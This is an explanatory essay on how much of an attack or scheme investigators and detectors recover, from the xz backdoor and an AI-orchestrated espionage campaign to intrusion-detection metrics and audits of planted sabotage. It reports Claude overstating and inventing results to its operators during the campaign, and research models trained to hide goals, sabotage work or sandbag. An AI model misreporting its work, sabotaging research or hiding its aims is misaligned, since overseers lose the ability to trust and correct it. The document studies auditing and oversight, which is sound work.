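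Freund came across the backdoor while running speed tests, according to a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that is evidently Freund's own. The writer wanted the computer to be as idle as possible for the tests, but the login program was surprisingly busy, even though it was rejecting every attempt. Measurements showed that it was spending the time in a library that belongs to XZ Utils. The writer then remembered an odd warning from the memory checker a few weeks earlier, just after some software updates, so two weak signs pointed to the same library. The writer adds that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

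Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, and sent Debian a preliminary report. He then traced the fault back to the XZ project itself. The project's history showed that one contributor's account had added the files and later tried to fix the errors they caused. Freund thought it less likely that an outsider had taken over the account than that its owner was involved, because the owner had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

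Other people extended the trace forward and backward. One extracted the malicious code, and another wrote a script to test whether a computer was vulnerable. Delalande (2024), replying on the same mailing list that day, hoped that developers would look more closely at recent changes to the core of Linux that involved the same contributor, which would extend the trace forward from the person instead of the file. Three days later, the programmer Russ Cox published *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which covers more than two years of apparently diligent work on the project by the account named "Jia Tan".

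The scheme took more than two years to carry out, and outsiders had worked out its main outline within days of the announcement. The first compromised version came out in late February and the second on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), so the backdoor was in public releases for about a month before anyone exposed it. The reconstruction was fast partly because open-source projects keep a permanent public record of who changed what, whereas a company that deletes its logs after a week could not have looked back two years.

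Freund's announcement was still only a partial reconstruction. He had not yet worked out what the code checked before it let someone in, and could say only that it probably allowed some form of unauthorised access. That was enough to advise people to update their systems at once.

The second case is an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

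The operators had divided the campaign into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the activity, in mid-September 2025, because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, faster than any person could work. Anthropic does not say exactly which signal led to the detection or how long the campaign had been running by then.

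Anthropic's staff then spent ten days mapping the operation. During that time, they banned accounts as they found them and notified the affected organisations. They also made extensive use of Claude, the same model the attackers had used, to analyse the data.

The records of the attack were not entirely reliable. Claude often overstated its results to its operators and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An investigator who trusted the transcripts would have counted break-ins that never happened. This problem is likely to recur whenever the main record of a scheme is an AI agent's own account of its work, which is a good reason to check that account against logs from the systems the agent touched.

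Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. There were signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for further operations, which Anthropic could not follow unless those teams also used Claude. The ten days therefore cover only the mapping of the part of the campaign Anthropic could see, and it does not estimate how much lay outside that part.

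## How much of an attack do detection systems recover?

Anthropic had no complete list of what the spies did, so it could not check how much its reconstruction had missed. Researchers can measure this when they test detection systems on recordings of staged attacks, because they have a list of the activity in each attack. In such tests, a system can find most of the attacks and still flag less than 1% of the activity in them.

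### Finding an attack and finding its parts

*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced attack detection precision (ADP), a measure that counts an attack as detected once the system finds one item that truly belongs to it. To calculate ADP, a tester goes down the system's ranking from most to least suspicious and records the largest share of attacks detected at each level of precision. ADP is the average of that share over all levels of precision from 0 to 1.

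Three other common measures depend on how many of an attack's items the system finds. Average precision uses the same ranking. Each time the tester reaches a guilty item, they note the precision so far, and then they average these figures over all the guilty items, including any near the bottom. The F1 score and the Matthews correlation apply once the system has a threshold and flags everything above it. If P is precision and R is recall, then

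F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The Matthews correlation measures how closely the flags match the guilty items. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the flags have nothing to do with guilt, and when guilty items are rare it is close to √(PR).

Suppose two monitors score the week's 10,000 records. The first ranks one of the clerk's eight steps first and the other seven 1,001st, 2,001st and so on down to 7,001st, and it flags only its top record. The second ranks all eight steps at the top and flags them all.

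| Measure | One step at the top | All eight at the top |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.13 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.35 | 1 |

Both monitors would give the firm a good reason to start an investigation, which is what ADP measures. But with the first monitor, the investigator would still have to find seven of the eight records.

### Four systems on the same recordings

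*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of measure. It uses four recordings (Cadets, FiveDirections, Trace and Theia) from a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Each is a provenance graph of the kind investigators trace, and contains both attacks and harmless activity.

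Three of the four systems tested, Velox, Orthrus and Magic, came from earlier research. The fourth, Theseus, was built for the study as a comparison. All four learn what normal activity looks like and score each process by how unusual it is.

Guerra and colleagues counted a process as part of an attack if it lay on both a forward trace from the attack's origin and a backward trace from its final effects. They did not score processes that only the forward trace reached, because they couldn't be confident that these belonged to the attack. As in the invented log, requiring both traces can leave out some of what the attackers did.

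Earlier studies had used different labels, thresholds and test days, which made their results hard to compare. Guerra and colleagues used the same rules for every system. They tested on the last days of each recording, which they kept out of training, and set each threshold at the highest score that any harmless process had received in an earlier validation period. They also trained each system five times from different random starting points and averaged the results, some of which were:

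| Recording | System | ADP | Precision | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Velox | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.007 | 0.266 |
| Cadets | Orthrus | 0.801 | 0.600 | 0.005 | 0.254 |
| Theia | Velox | 0.512 | 0.141 | 0.097 | 0.028 |
| Theia | Theseus | 0.469 | 0.605 | 0.251 | 0.551 |

On Cadets, Velox looks excellent by the first two measures and almost useless by F1. Its recall follows from its precision and F1:

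R = (F1 × P) / (2P − F1) = (0.007 × 0.883) / (1.766 − 0.007) ≈ 0.0035,

or about a third of 1%. Other figures in the paper imply that the Cadets test contained about 1,400 attack processes, so Velox flagged about five of them, with hardly any false alarms.

This recall is approximate because the precision and F1 are averages over five runs, and calculating recall from averages doesn't generally give the average recall. The error should be small, since F1 is almost exactly twice the recall when recall is this low, whatever the precision. The differences between runs matter more. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.006, nearly as large as F1 itself, so some runs probably found several times as many attack processes as others.

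On Theia, which system scores higher depends on the measure. Velox has the higher ADP, but Theseus has more than twice its F1 and about twenty times its average precision. Velox's 0.043 lead on ADP could be chance, since it is only a little larger than the standard deviations between runs (0.029 for Velox and 0.038 for Theseus), but its deficit on average precision is far too large for that. At its threshold, Velox found about five of 67 attack processes. Its AUROC was 0.491, slightly worse than guessing, so it apparently ranked a few attack processes near the top and the rest no higher than harmless ones.

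A high AUROC can be just as misleading. On Trace, Magic had an AUROC of 0.997 but an average precision of 0.006, and it flagged no attack processes. The paper's figures imply that Trace contained about 2.5 million harmless processes and only 49 from attacks. With an AUROC of 0.997, an attack process scores below 0.3% of the harmless ones on average, or about 7,500 processes.

Some of the low recall comes from the cautious thresholds. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold on Theia to 0.6 times its original value, its F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.623, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.03%. But neither Velox nor Theseus recovered much of the attacks in Cadets or FiveDirections at any threshold they tried.

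One could object that a detector only has to provide a starting point, since an investigator can trace the rest of the attack from a few correct flags. Orthrus works on this principle. *ORTHRUS* (2025) describes how it flags suspicious nodes and then traces their connections to rebuild the attack's path, and reports that this leaves analysts with far fewer nodes to inspect than earlier systems did. The objection has some force, because Guerra and colleagues measured how well the systems scored processes, not what an analyst could have traced from them. But tracing needs at least one correct flag. In their test, Orthrus flagged practically no attack processes on three of the four recordings. On Cadets, its average precision figure for flagged items, 0.600, fits three runs in which every flag was correct and two in which none was. (They had switched off a part of Orthrus that adjusts to the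 scores from the test period, because a working system would not have those scores in advance.)

### A list of familiar programs

Guerra and colleagues also tried a rule, which they call an allowlist, that involves no learning about behaviour. It flags every process whose program name or file path did not appear in the training data. A similar rule in the clerk's firm would flag everything involving a supplier that was not on the books last month. It would catch all eight steps of the theft, but it would also flag all business with honest new suppliers.

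At the chosen thresholds, the allowlist had the best F1 and Matthews correlation on all four recordings:

| Recording | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 1% | 43% | 0.021 |
| FiveDirections | 4% | 0.3% | 0.006 |
| Trace | 82% | 6% | 0.107 |
| Theia | 60% | 18% | 0.273 |

Because the allowlist does so well on these recordings, a good score on them is weak evidence that a system has learned how attacks unfold. It may have learned little more than which names are new. Learned systems can still be useful. With the lower threshold on Theia, Theseus beat the allowlist on both measures and raised fewer false alarms. Guerra and colleagues don't recommend the allowlist as a defence, since some attacks use only programs already on the computer.

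The recordings may also contain too little information for a better system to outperform the others. In Cadets, only 24% of the descriptive fields that Guerra and colleagues checked were filled in, and nearly 225,000 processes shared 130 different commands. FiveDirections recorded a command for only 3% of its processes. Theseus clearly beat the other learned systems on only one of the four recordings, Theia, where 87% of the fields were filled in. This fits the idea that richer records make it possible to recover more of an attack, but the recordings also differ in their attacks and harmless activity, so the comparison can't prove it.

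### Alarms near an attack

A published precision may not describe the alarms an operator would receive. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited the released code of nine detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 93.8%, but only seven of the 994 alarms it raised on Cadets (0.7%) were on nodes that its own list marks as part of an attack.

The difference comes from neighbourhood credit. This rule counts a labelled node as found if there is an alarm within two links of it, and excludes a false alarm if it is within two links of a labelled node. It therefore credits the detector with finding 12,847 of the 12,852 labelled nodes from 994 alarms, and excludes 144 of the 987 false alarms. The reported precision is 12,847 divided by 13,690, both much larger than the number of alarms.

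Under the rule, the clerk's monitor could get a perfect score without flagging any step of the theft. Suppose the firm draws a graph that links every record to the employee who made it, and the monitor's only alert is on an honest refund by the clerk. The refund is one link from the clerk, and the clerk is one link from each step of the theft. The monitor would get credit for all eight steps, and the false alert would not count against it, so its precision and recall would both be 100%.

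Giving credit for a near miss is somewhat reasonable, because an alert on an honest refund could lead a reviewer to the clerk. But an alarm can be close to an attack by chance. Moon and colleagues found that many of Velox's false alarms were near labelled nodes, but so were many of the similar harmless nodes they used for comparison. Neighbourhood credit also doesn't reflect how much work remains for the investigator, who would still have to pick out, from a hundred records, the eight that belong to the clerk's attack.

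Researchers don't agree on how large the attacks in these recordings are. ThreaTrace's list of attack nodes for Cadets has 12,852 entries, while the list used for Orthrus has 46. With the shorter list, nine of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms are correct instead of seven, but its precision with neighbourhood credit falls from 93.8% to 3.7%. Moon and colleagues do not say which list is right. Any recall figure, including the third of 1% for Velox, is therefore only as reliable as the list used to calculate it.

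Moon and colleagues also found inflated ADP scores. Training a detector produces several saved versions, and the code for several detectors picked the version that did best on the test. A company could not do this with attacks that haven't happened yet. When Moon and colleagues used the final version instead, average ADP fell by 0.16 to 0.33 in their four main comparisons. For Velox on Theia, it fell from 0.755 to 0.423. The order of Velox and Orthrus on each recording stayed the same, so this error can make scores far too high without changing the ranking.

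The audit also gives a reason to think that the ADP of 0.870 that Guerra and colleagues reported for Velox on Cadets is too high. Velox is supposed to judge each node by its own description, but a fault in its released code also gave it information about the node's number of connections. Correcting the fault lowered Velox's average ADP on Cadets by about 0.38 in one set of paired runs. Guerra and colleagues ran Velox through PIDSMaker, a shared software package in which Moon and colleagues found the same fault.

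Even a sound ADP score doesn't measure how many alerts an analyst must read to see every attack. One trained copy of Orthrus had an ADP of 0.501, but the last attack didn't appear in its ranking until position 6,754. Arrival order can matter too. When Moon and colleagues replayed another recording with a limit of ten alerts, earlier alerts filled the queue and both correct ones were lost. In a separate test with the same limit, the queue kept both attacks, so Moon and colleagues present the loss as a counterexample to relying on rankings, not as a typical result.

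### Counting sub-steps in commercial products

Many companies judge security products by the ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE runs. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. In each round, MITRE's staff imitate known groups of attackers on a test network where vendors have installed their products. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, explain that MITRE divides each attack into steps and sub-steps and grades every product on every sub-step. The 2022 round had five grades:

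| Grade | What the product did |
|---|---|
| None | Showed no record of the event |
| Telemetry | Recorded the event but didn't judge it malicious |
| General | Judged it malicious without explaining why or how the attacker did it |
| Tactic | Also identified the attacker's purpose |
| Technique | Identified both the purpose and the method |

A product's coverage depends heavily on whether one counts steps or sub-steps, and on whether one counts everything the product recorded or only what raised an alarm. After the 2020 round, the security company CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps contained 174 sub-steps. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of them (87%) and raised an alarm on only 64 (37%). The 100% figure resembles ADP, because a product can get credit for a whole step without detecting all its parts.

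Even a top grade on a sub-step may be weak evidence that a system would detect other attacks that use the same technique. MITRE's *Summiting the Pyramid 2026* (2026) gives the example of scheduling a task on a Windows computer, which an attacker can do in several ways. It proposes measuring "implementation coverage". A defender who can detect two of eight known ways would report 2/8 instead of marking the whole technique as covered.

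The latest published results appear to be those from the 2025 round, released that December (MITRE, 2025). MITRE tested products from eleven vendors against imitations of attacks by the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda. For the first time, the evaluation included attacks on cloud services and the attackers' early reconnaissance. MITRE also changed the detection test to favour reliable alerts with useful context. It publishes results for each product but doesn't rank them, and its announcement gives no overall detection rate. Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round.

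Several vendors advertised 100% detection or protection in particular categories of MITRE's 2025 ATT&CK evaluations, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. After the previous round, an analyst at the research firm Forrester had warned that vendors who claim 100% may be showing only favourable results or using settings unrealistic for a real company.

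Even if such a claim is accurate and a product raises a correct alert on every sub-step, an analyst could still receive each alert separately, with nothing to indicate that they belong to one attack. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost Of Alert Volumes* found that most products in the 2024 round raised an alert whenever they judged a step potentially malicious, whether or not they had connected it to an incident. One product raised more than a million alerts for three attack scenarios. Only a very few products showed the whole attack while keeping the number of alerts per attack in single digits.

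In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of detections for each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Forrester thinks the products with few detections did not necessarily miss more of the attack, because vendors increasingly combine related alerts into a single case. If products were scored by the number of sub-steps they detected, one that presents a complete case would score the same as one that leaves the analyst to assemble it from hundreds of alerts.

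An analyst in a real company must also separate the attack from harmless activity. MITRE included one test in which every action was harmless, and three of the eleven products blocked something. MITRE dropped another test, which involved changes to the systems that verify users' identities. Although the testers had planned the attack themselves, they could not find a fair way to score malicious changes that were so hard to tell from an administrator's legitimate work.

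Shen and colleagues tried to measure linking directly, using the 2022 results. They graphed how each attack's steps depended on one another, then kept only the steps that each product had recorded. If a missing step broke the chain on one computer, the graph split into extra pieces. The graphs for 25 of the 30 products had no extra pieces, but those for Rapid7, Cylance and Cisco had 13, 11 and 10 pieces instead of six.

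This is encouraging, but it shows only that most products had recorded enough to connect the steps. Shen and colleagues connected the steps themselves, with full knowledge of the attack, and counted steps that a product had recorded without raising an alarm. In Tan and colleagues' supply-chain attacks, the logs also held some evidence of every step that their program missed.

The 2022 round also tested whether products could block attacks, which gives a little evidence about how well they used their records. In one scenario, three of the 22 products waited or did nothing after the malicious intent was clear, even though their records connected the relevant steps. Products also blocked fewer attacks in some tests that presented only a fragment of a longer attack. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that context helps, but some of those fragments also contained stealthier steps, so the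 lack of context may not be the main reason. Shen and colleagues also found no evidence that any product used information from one computer to protect another, even when the same attacker returned with the same tools.

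## Do human and AI auditors who find one planted fault find the rest?

When researchers have planted several faults in the same piece of work, most auditors have missed most of them, including many who had already found one and so had good reason to look for more. Unlike the products in MITRE's tests, which watch a network during an attack, auditors examine finished work and have time to read it as a whole.

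### Twenty-two research projects

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues tested this on AI safety research in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). AI companies plan to hand much of this research to AI agents, and an agent with a harmful aim could corrupt it. A human expert stood in for such an agent, first carrying out ten small studies honestly and then producing twelve sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions.

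The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted faults. Shenoy and colleagues class 17 of them as major, because the main conclusion would stay badly distorted until someone corrected them. The other 16 did less damage, such as weakening a secondary result.

Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, 55 of them on sabotaged projects. Each auditor had the researcher's report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and usually two audits written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Auditors could also use other AI models and rerun experiments with no limit on computing power. They knew each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. After 90 minutes, they gave a probability of sabotage and five guesses about specific faults, with a fix for each.

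The auditors could barely tell the sabotaged projects from the honest ones. Their median probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. Answering 50% every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error.

They also identified few of the faults. Several people audited each project, so there were 155 chances to identify a fault. Auditors fully identified the fault 27 times (17%), meaning that their proposed fix would have solved the problem. They partly identified it 14 times (9%) and missed it 114 times (74%). At least one person fully identified 14 of the 33 faults. Auditors only partly identified three more, and everyone missed the other 16.

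Of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects, 22 found no planted fault and ten found only minor ones. The other 23 at least partly identified a major fault, and 11 of those covered every major fault in the project. The figure of 11 overstates the auditors' success, because the twelve projects had only 17 major faults in total, so identifying one was often enough to cover them all.

One project had three major faults and three minor ones. All five of its auditors fully identified the same major fault within 30 minutes, because an experiment in the project's own records pointed directly to it. They each had another hour. By the end, none of them had identified either of the other major faults, and all they had found of the minor ones was part of one fault, which a single auditor noticed. (One auditor's description of the first fault had also become less precise.)

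Extra time helped only a little overall. Auditors submitted interim reports after 30 and 60 minutes, and the number of full identifications rose from 22 in the first reports to 27 in the last. Nine of the original 22 no longer counted as full identifications in the last reports. Some auditors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, though the graders may also have judged similar answers differently.

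Adding people helped more than adding time. If a partial identification counts as half, one 90-minute audit found 25% of the major faults on average, while three 30-minute reports by different people found 39% between them. This comparison favors the group because it counts every correct diagnosis and ignores the wrong ones, whereas a real firm would have to work out which were correct. On the sabotaged projects, 195 of the 259 suggestions with a recorded confidence matched no planted fault. The auditors' confidence did little to distinguish the correct suggestions, with a median of 30% for those and 20% for the rest.

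Identifying a fault and suspecting sabotage did not always go together. In one project, one of the three auditors fully identified the major fault but still thought the project was probably honest. That can be reasonable, because honest researchers also make serious mistakes. In three other projects, two of them nearly identical, no person or AI model identified any fault, yet the human auditors' suspicions separated these projects from honest ones better than usual, with an AUROC of 0.75. With so few projects this could easily be luck, but it fits the theory that people can detect a problem without being able to locate it.

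### How AI auditors compared

Shenoy and colleagues also had nine AI models audit every project twice, using two different sets of instructions. The table shows the three strongest at identifying faults:

| Auditor | AUROC | Faults fully identified | Lead over people, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% | 14 (−6 to 34) |
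| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% | 10 (−2 to 22) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% | 8 (−2 to 17) |

The best models probably identify more faults than people do, but ten studies are too few to be sure, and all three intervals include zero. The evidence that they are better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones is even weaker. But the models mostly worked under worse conditions. Unlike the human auditors, they couldn't run experiments, had no other audits to consult, and never learned the right answers to earlier projects. Shenoy and colleagues had used four of the ten studies to develop the models' instructions, but the models still did better when those studies were left out.

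Adding auditors again turned up more faults. Two Fable 5.1 audits of each project at least partly identified 17 of the 33 faults, as many as all the human audits combined. Sol fully identified two faults that no person had identified even in part, and people fully identified one that every model missed. The 25 people and nine models all failed to fully identify 13 of the faults, including five major ones that they all missed completely.

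One expert, who already knew the honest results, created all the sabotage, so these percentages may not carry over to other saboteurs or to AI agents. They are also not an upper limit on how well auditors could do. Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better, although self-reported experience was not clearly related to success among the 15 auditors they could compare.

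### Searching a model for its hidden goal

Other experiments ask auditors to recover an aim instead of a list of faults. The best known is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged four teams of researchers to identify the goal. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data, succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not succeed.

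The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A team could find many of these habits without understanding the goal behind them, which was to give whatever answers the model believed would score highly with the automatic graders used in AI training. The training data included documents describing the graders' supposed preferences, so a team that searched the data for one habit could find an explanation that covered the others.

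In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses and found the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would have had a 43% chance of at least one success, so the extra agents seem to have helped less than one might hope. They may have fixated on the same ideas, or the right answer may have been lost when their findings were combined. Access mattered, as it had for the human teams, and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

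*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58% with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied passages for the target model to continue.

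Some tools produced good clues but didn't help the agent reach the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give three main reasons: the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't tell useful clues from noise, or failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. The third is like the reviewer at the clerk's firm who opens a correct alert and closes the case.

An audit can also fail because the model barely shows the planted fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. A model passed if it showed its supposed behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The comparison model suggests that these 13 were smaller versions of the models that produced the success rates above, so those rates may not be affected.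 But anyone who scores auditors against a list of planted faults should first check that the models show them.

Summarising results can also hide important clues. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI agent tested all five and wrote reports. Its overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, but a human auditor who worked through the results classified every model correctly within two hours.

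The agent had noticed the evidence against the other two. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly when it summarised a single transcript, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An overseer who read only the final report would not know that this evidence existed.

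Treutlein and colleagues' result applies only to saboteurs that make no effort to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game, in which auditors looking for deliberate underperformance classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Peer reviewers can miss most of the errors planted in a paper, even though medical journals have been checking work for much longer than AI auditors have. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied typically found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the paper's authorship from reviewers or asking them to sign their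 reports made no difference.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2008, described in *Keep calm and carry on*. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. The papers were reports of medical trials with the original authors' names removed (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*). On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026).

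For the paper where reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been at most about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally good and finding one error had no bearing on finding another. The extra spread means that some reviewers were consistently better or more thorough than others. It also implies that reviewers who found a given error had found, on average, about 37% of the other eight, compared with an overall rate of 29%. A reviewer who found one error would therefore still usually have missed most of the others.

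Using several reviewers helps here too, but not enough. Three reviewers who work independently and each find 29% of the errors on average will together find at most about 64%, and fewer if some errors are hard for everyone to find. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which combined the results of randomised trials, found that training reviewers did not improve the quality of their reports.

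These experiments may underestimate how many faults reviewers can find. Reviewers advise an editor, and one who has found two fatal errors may see no point in listing seven more. They were also expecting honest mistakes, whereas an auditor who suspects sabotage has more reason to continue, because the remaining faults may matter most.

### Does finding one fault make people miss the next?

The peer-review figures compare different reviewers, so they can't show how finding an error affects the person who finds it. Testing that requires two versions of the same material, one with both faults and one with only the second. If people miss the second fault more often when the first is present, the first is making the second harder to find.

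Radiologists have long worried about an effect they call satisfaction of search. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, finding one abnormality in an image can make people less likely to report a second than if the second had been there alone. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors found a tumour in her right breast. A later scan showed another in the left, and when doctors looked again at the original mammogram, they saw a sign of it that they had overlooked.

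The name "satisfaction of search" comes from a 1960s theory that a radiologist who finds something feels satisfied and stops looking. Researchers first tested this about 30 years later. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) describes how Berbaum and colleagues compared the time radiologists spent on chest X-rays with one abnormality and with several. If radiologists stopped after their first find, they should have finished sooner when there were several abnormalities, but they spent the same amount of time on both. Some researchers now prefer the name "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

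Researchers still disagree about whether people miss a second target because they stop searching early. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who missed the second target did tend to stop early. The task only imitated the reading of medical images, which may explain part of the disagreement. The effect itself has also varied between studies. When Berbaum and colleagues repeated the chest experiment with digital images in 2015, a first abnormality did not make radiologists less accurate at detecting other abnormalities, but it did make them more reluctant to report any others.

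*Satisfaction of search awareness in trauma radiology* mentions two other possible causes. Keeping track of the first finding may use up attention and memory, or people may develop a "perceptual set", a tendency to notice the details they consider important and disregard others. The right remedy depends on the cause. A minimum search time would help people who stop early but do little for people who keep looking for the wrong thing. They might benefit more from a second reader who hasn't heard about the first finding.

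Every auditor in Shenoy and colleagues' study had to work for 90 minutes and make five guesses, so early stopping can't easily explain why they missed faults. The five auditors who found the same major fault may have become preoccupied with it, or the other faults may have been harder to find. Researchers could test this by correcting the major fault and giving the project to new auditors. If the new auditors found more of the other five faults than the first group did, the major fault had been a distraction; if not, auditors would need better ways of finding difficult faults.

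### Estimating how many faults remain

Outside an experiment, an overseer has no list of the planted faults and so can't calculate an auditor's recall directly, but can estimate it from the findings of two auditors who work separately. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

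Suppose one auditor finds six faults, another finds five, and three of these are the same. The first auditor found three of the second auditor's five, which suggests a recall of 60%. If six faults are 60% of the total, there are ten in all. In general, if the auditors find a and b faults and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = ab / m,

which here is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together the auditors have found eight different faults, so about two remain. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If they had shared two faults instead of three, it would have been 15, and with four it would have been 7.5.

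The calculation assumes that the first auditor is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the second auditor found it. This is false if some faults are hard for everyone to find. Both auditors will then find mostly the easy ones, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low.

For example, suppose there are ten faults, and each auditor finds each of the five easy ones with probability 0.8 and each of the five hard ones with probability 0.1. On average, each auditor finds 4.5 faults, and 3.25 are found by both (5 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.1²). The estimated total is typically around 4.5² / 3.25, or 6.2. Together the auditors find 5.75 faults on average, so the audit will look nearly finished when more than four faults remain.

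The same thing happens whenever faults vary in difficulty. If two equally good auditors work independently and each finds fault i with probability pᵢ, the estimate is roughly

(p₁ + p₂ + … )² / (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

This equals the true number of faults if all the probabilities are the same and is smaller if they differ, so making the auditors independent doesn't remove the problem.

The true number of faults in Shenoy and colleagues' study is known, so their results show how large the error can be. Counting partial identifications as half, one human audit found 21.9% of the 33 faults on average, or about 7.2. Two audits of the same project together found an average of 33.9%, or about 11.2. The average overlap was therefore about 3.3 faults (7.2 + 7.2 − 11.2, calculated before rounding). From these figures, capture-recapture estimates a total of about 16 faults, less than half the true number.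 It would suggest that two auditors had missed about five faults, when they had missed about 22.

The same calculation for the two audits by each of the best AI models gives about 16 faults for Fable 5.1 and 15 each for Astra and Sol. People and models together fully identified 20 faults, so all these estimates are lower than the number actually found. Differences in difficulty are probably not the only reason. Human auditors of the same project usually received the same AI-written audits, which could lead them to the same faults. Each pair of AI audits came from a single model, which could have a similar effect.

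The project with six faults is an extreme case. If two of its auditors had each found only the obvious major fault, the estimate would have been 1 × 1 / 1, or one fault in total. Their agreement would have made the audit look complete even though they had missed five faults.

Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of faults. If one auditor checks the code and the other checks the conclusions, few faults may appear on both lists even when the two have together found nearly all of them. False reports also raise the estimate, because two auditors are less likely to make the same wrong guess than to find the same obvious fault. If two auditors each report five faults and only one appears on both lists, the estimate is 25 faults, even if most of the reports are wrong. An overseer should therefore check which reported faults are real before calculating the estimate. Even then, a high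 estimate is a better reason to continue an audit than a low one is to stop.

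## How should a detector be scored when it finds only part of a scheme?

Suppose an auditor at the clerk's firm reports a 60% chance that someone stole from the firm this week and names three suspicious records, two of which were part of the theft. To compare this report with another auditor's, the firm has to score both the probability and the list. The choice of score matters because people learn to do whatever earns points, and developers keep the programs that score highest.

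Weather forecasters faced the same problem. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that a forecaster might let the scoring system "do the forecasting for him", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather.

### Scores that reward honesty

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything they didn't believe. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the penalty

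(p − x)²,

where p is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Brier's original formula adds the penalties for "yes" and "no", which doubles the result.) The auditor who says 60% gets a penalty of 0.16 if there was a theft and 0.36 if there wasn't.

The proof that honesty pays is short. If the auditor believes the probability is q but reports p, the penalty they should expect is

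q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

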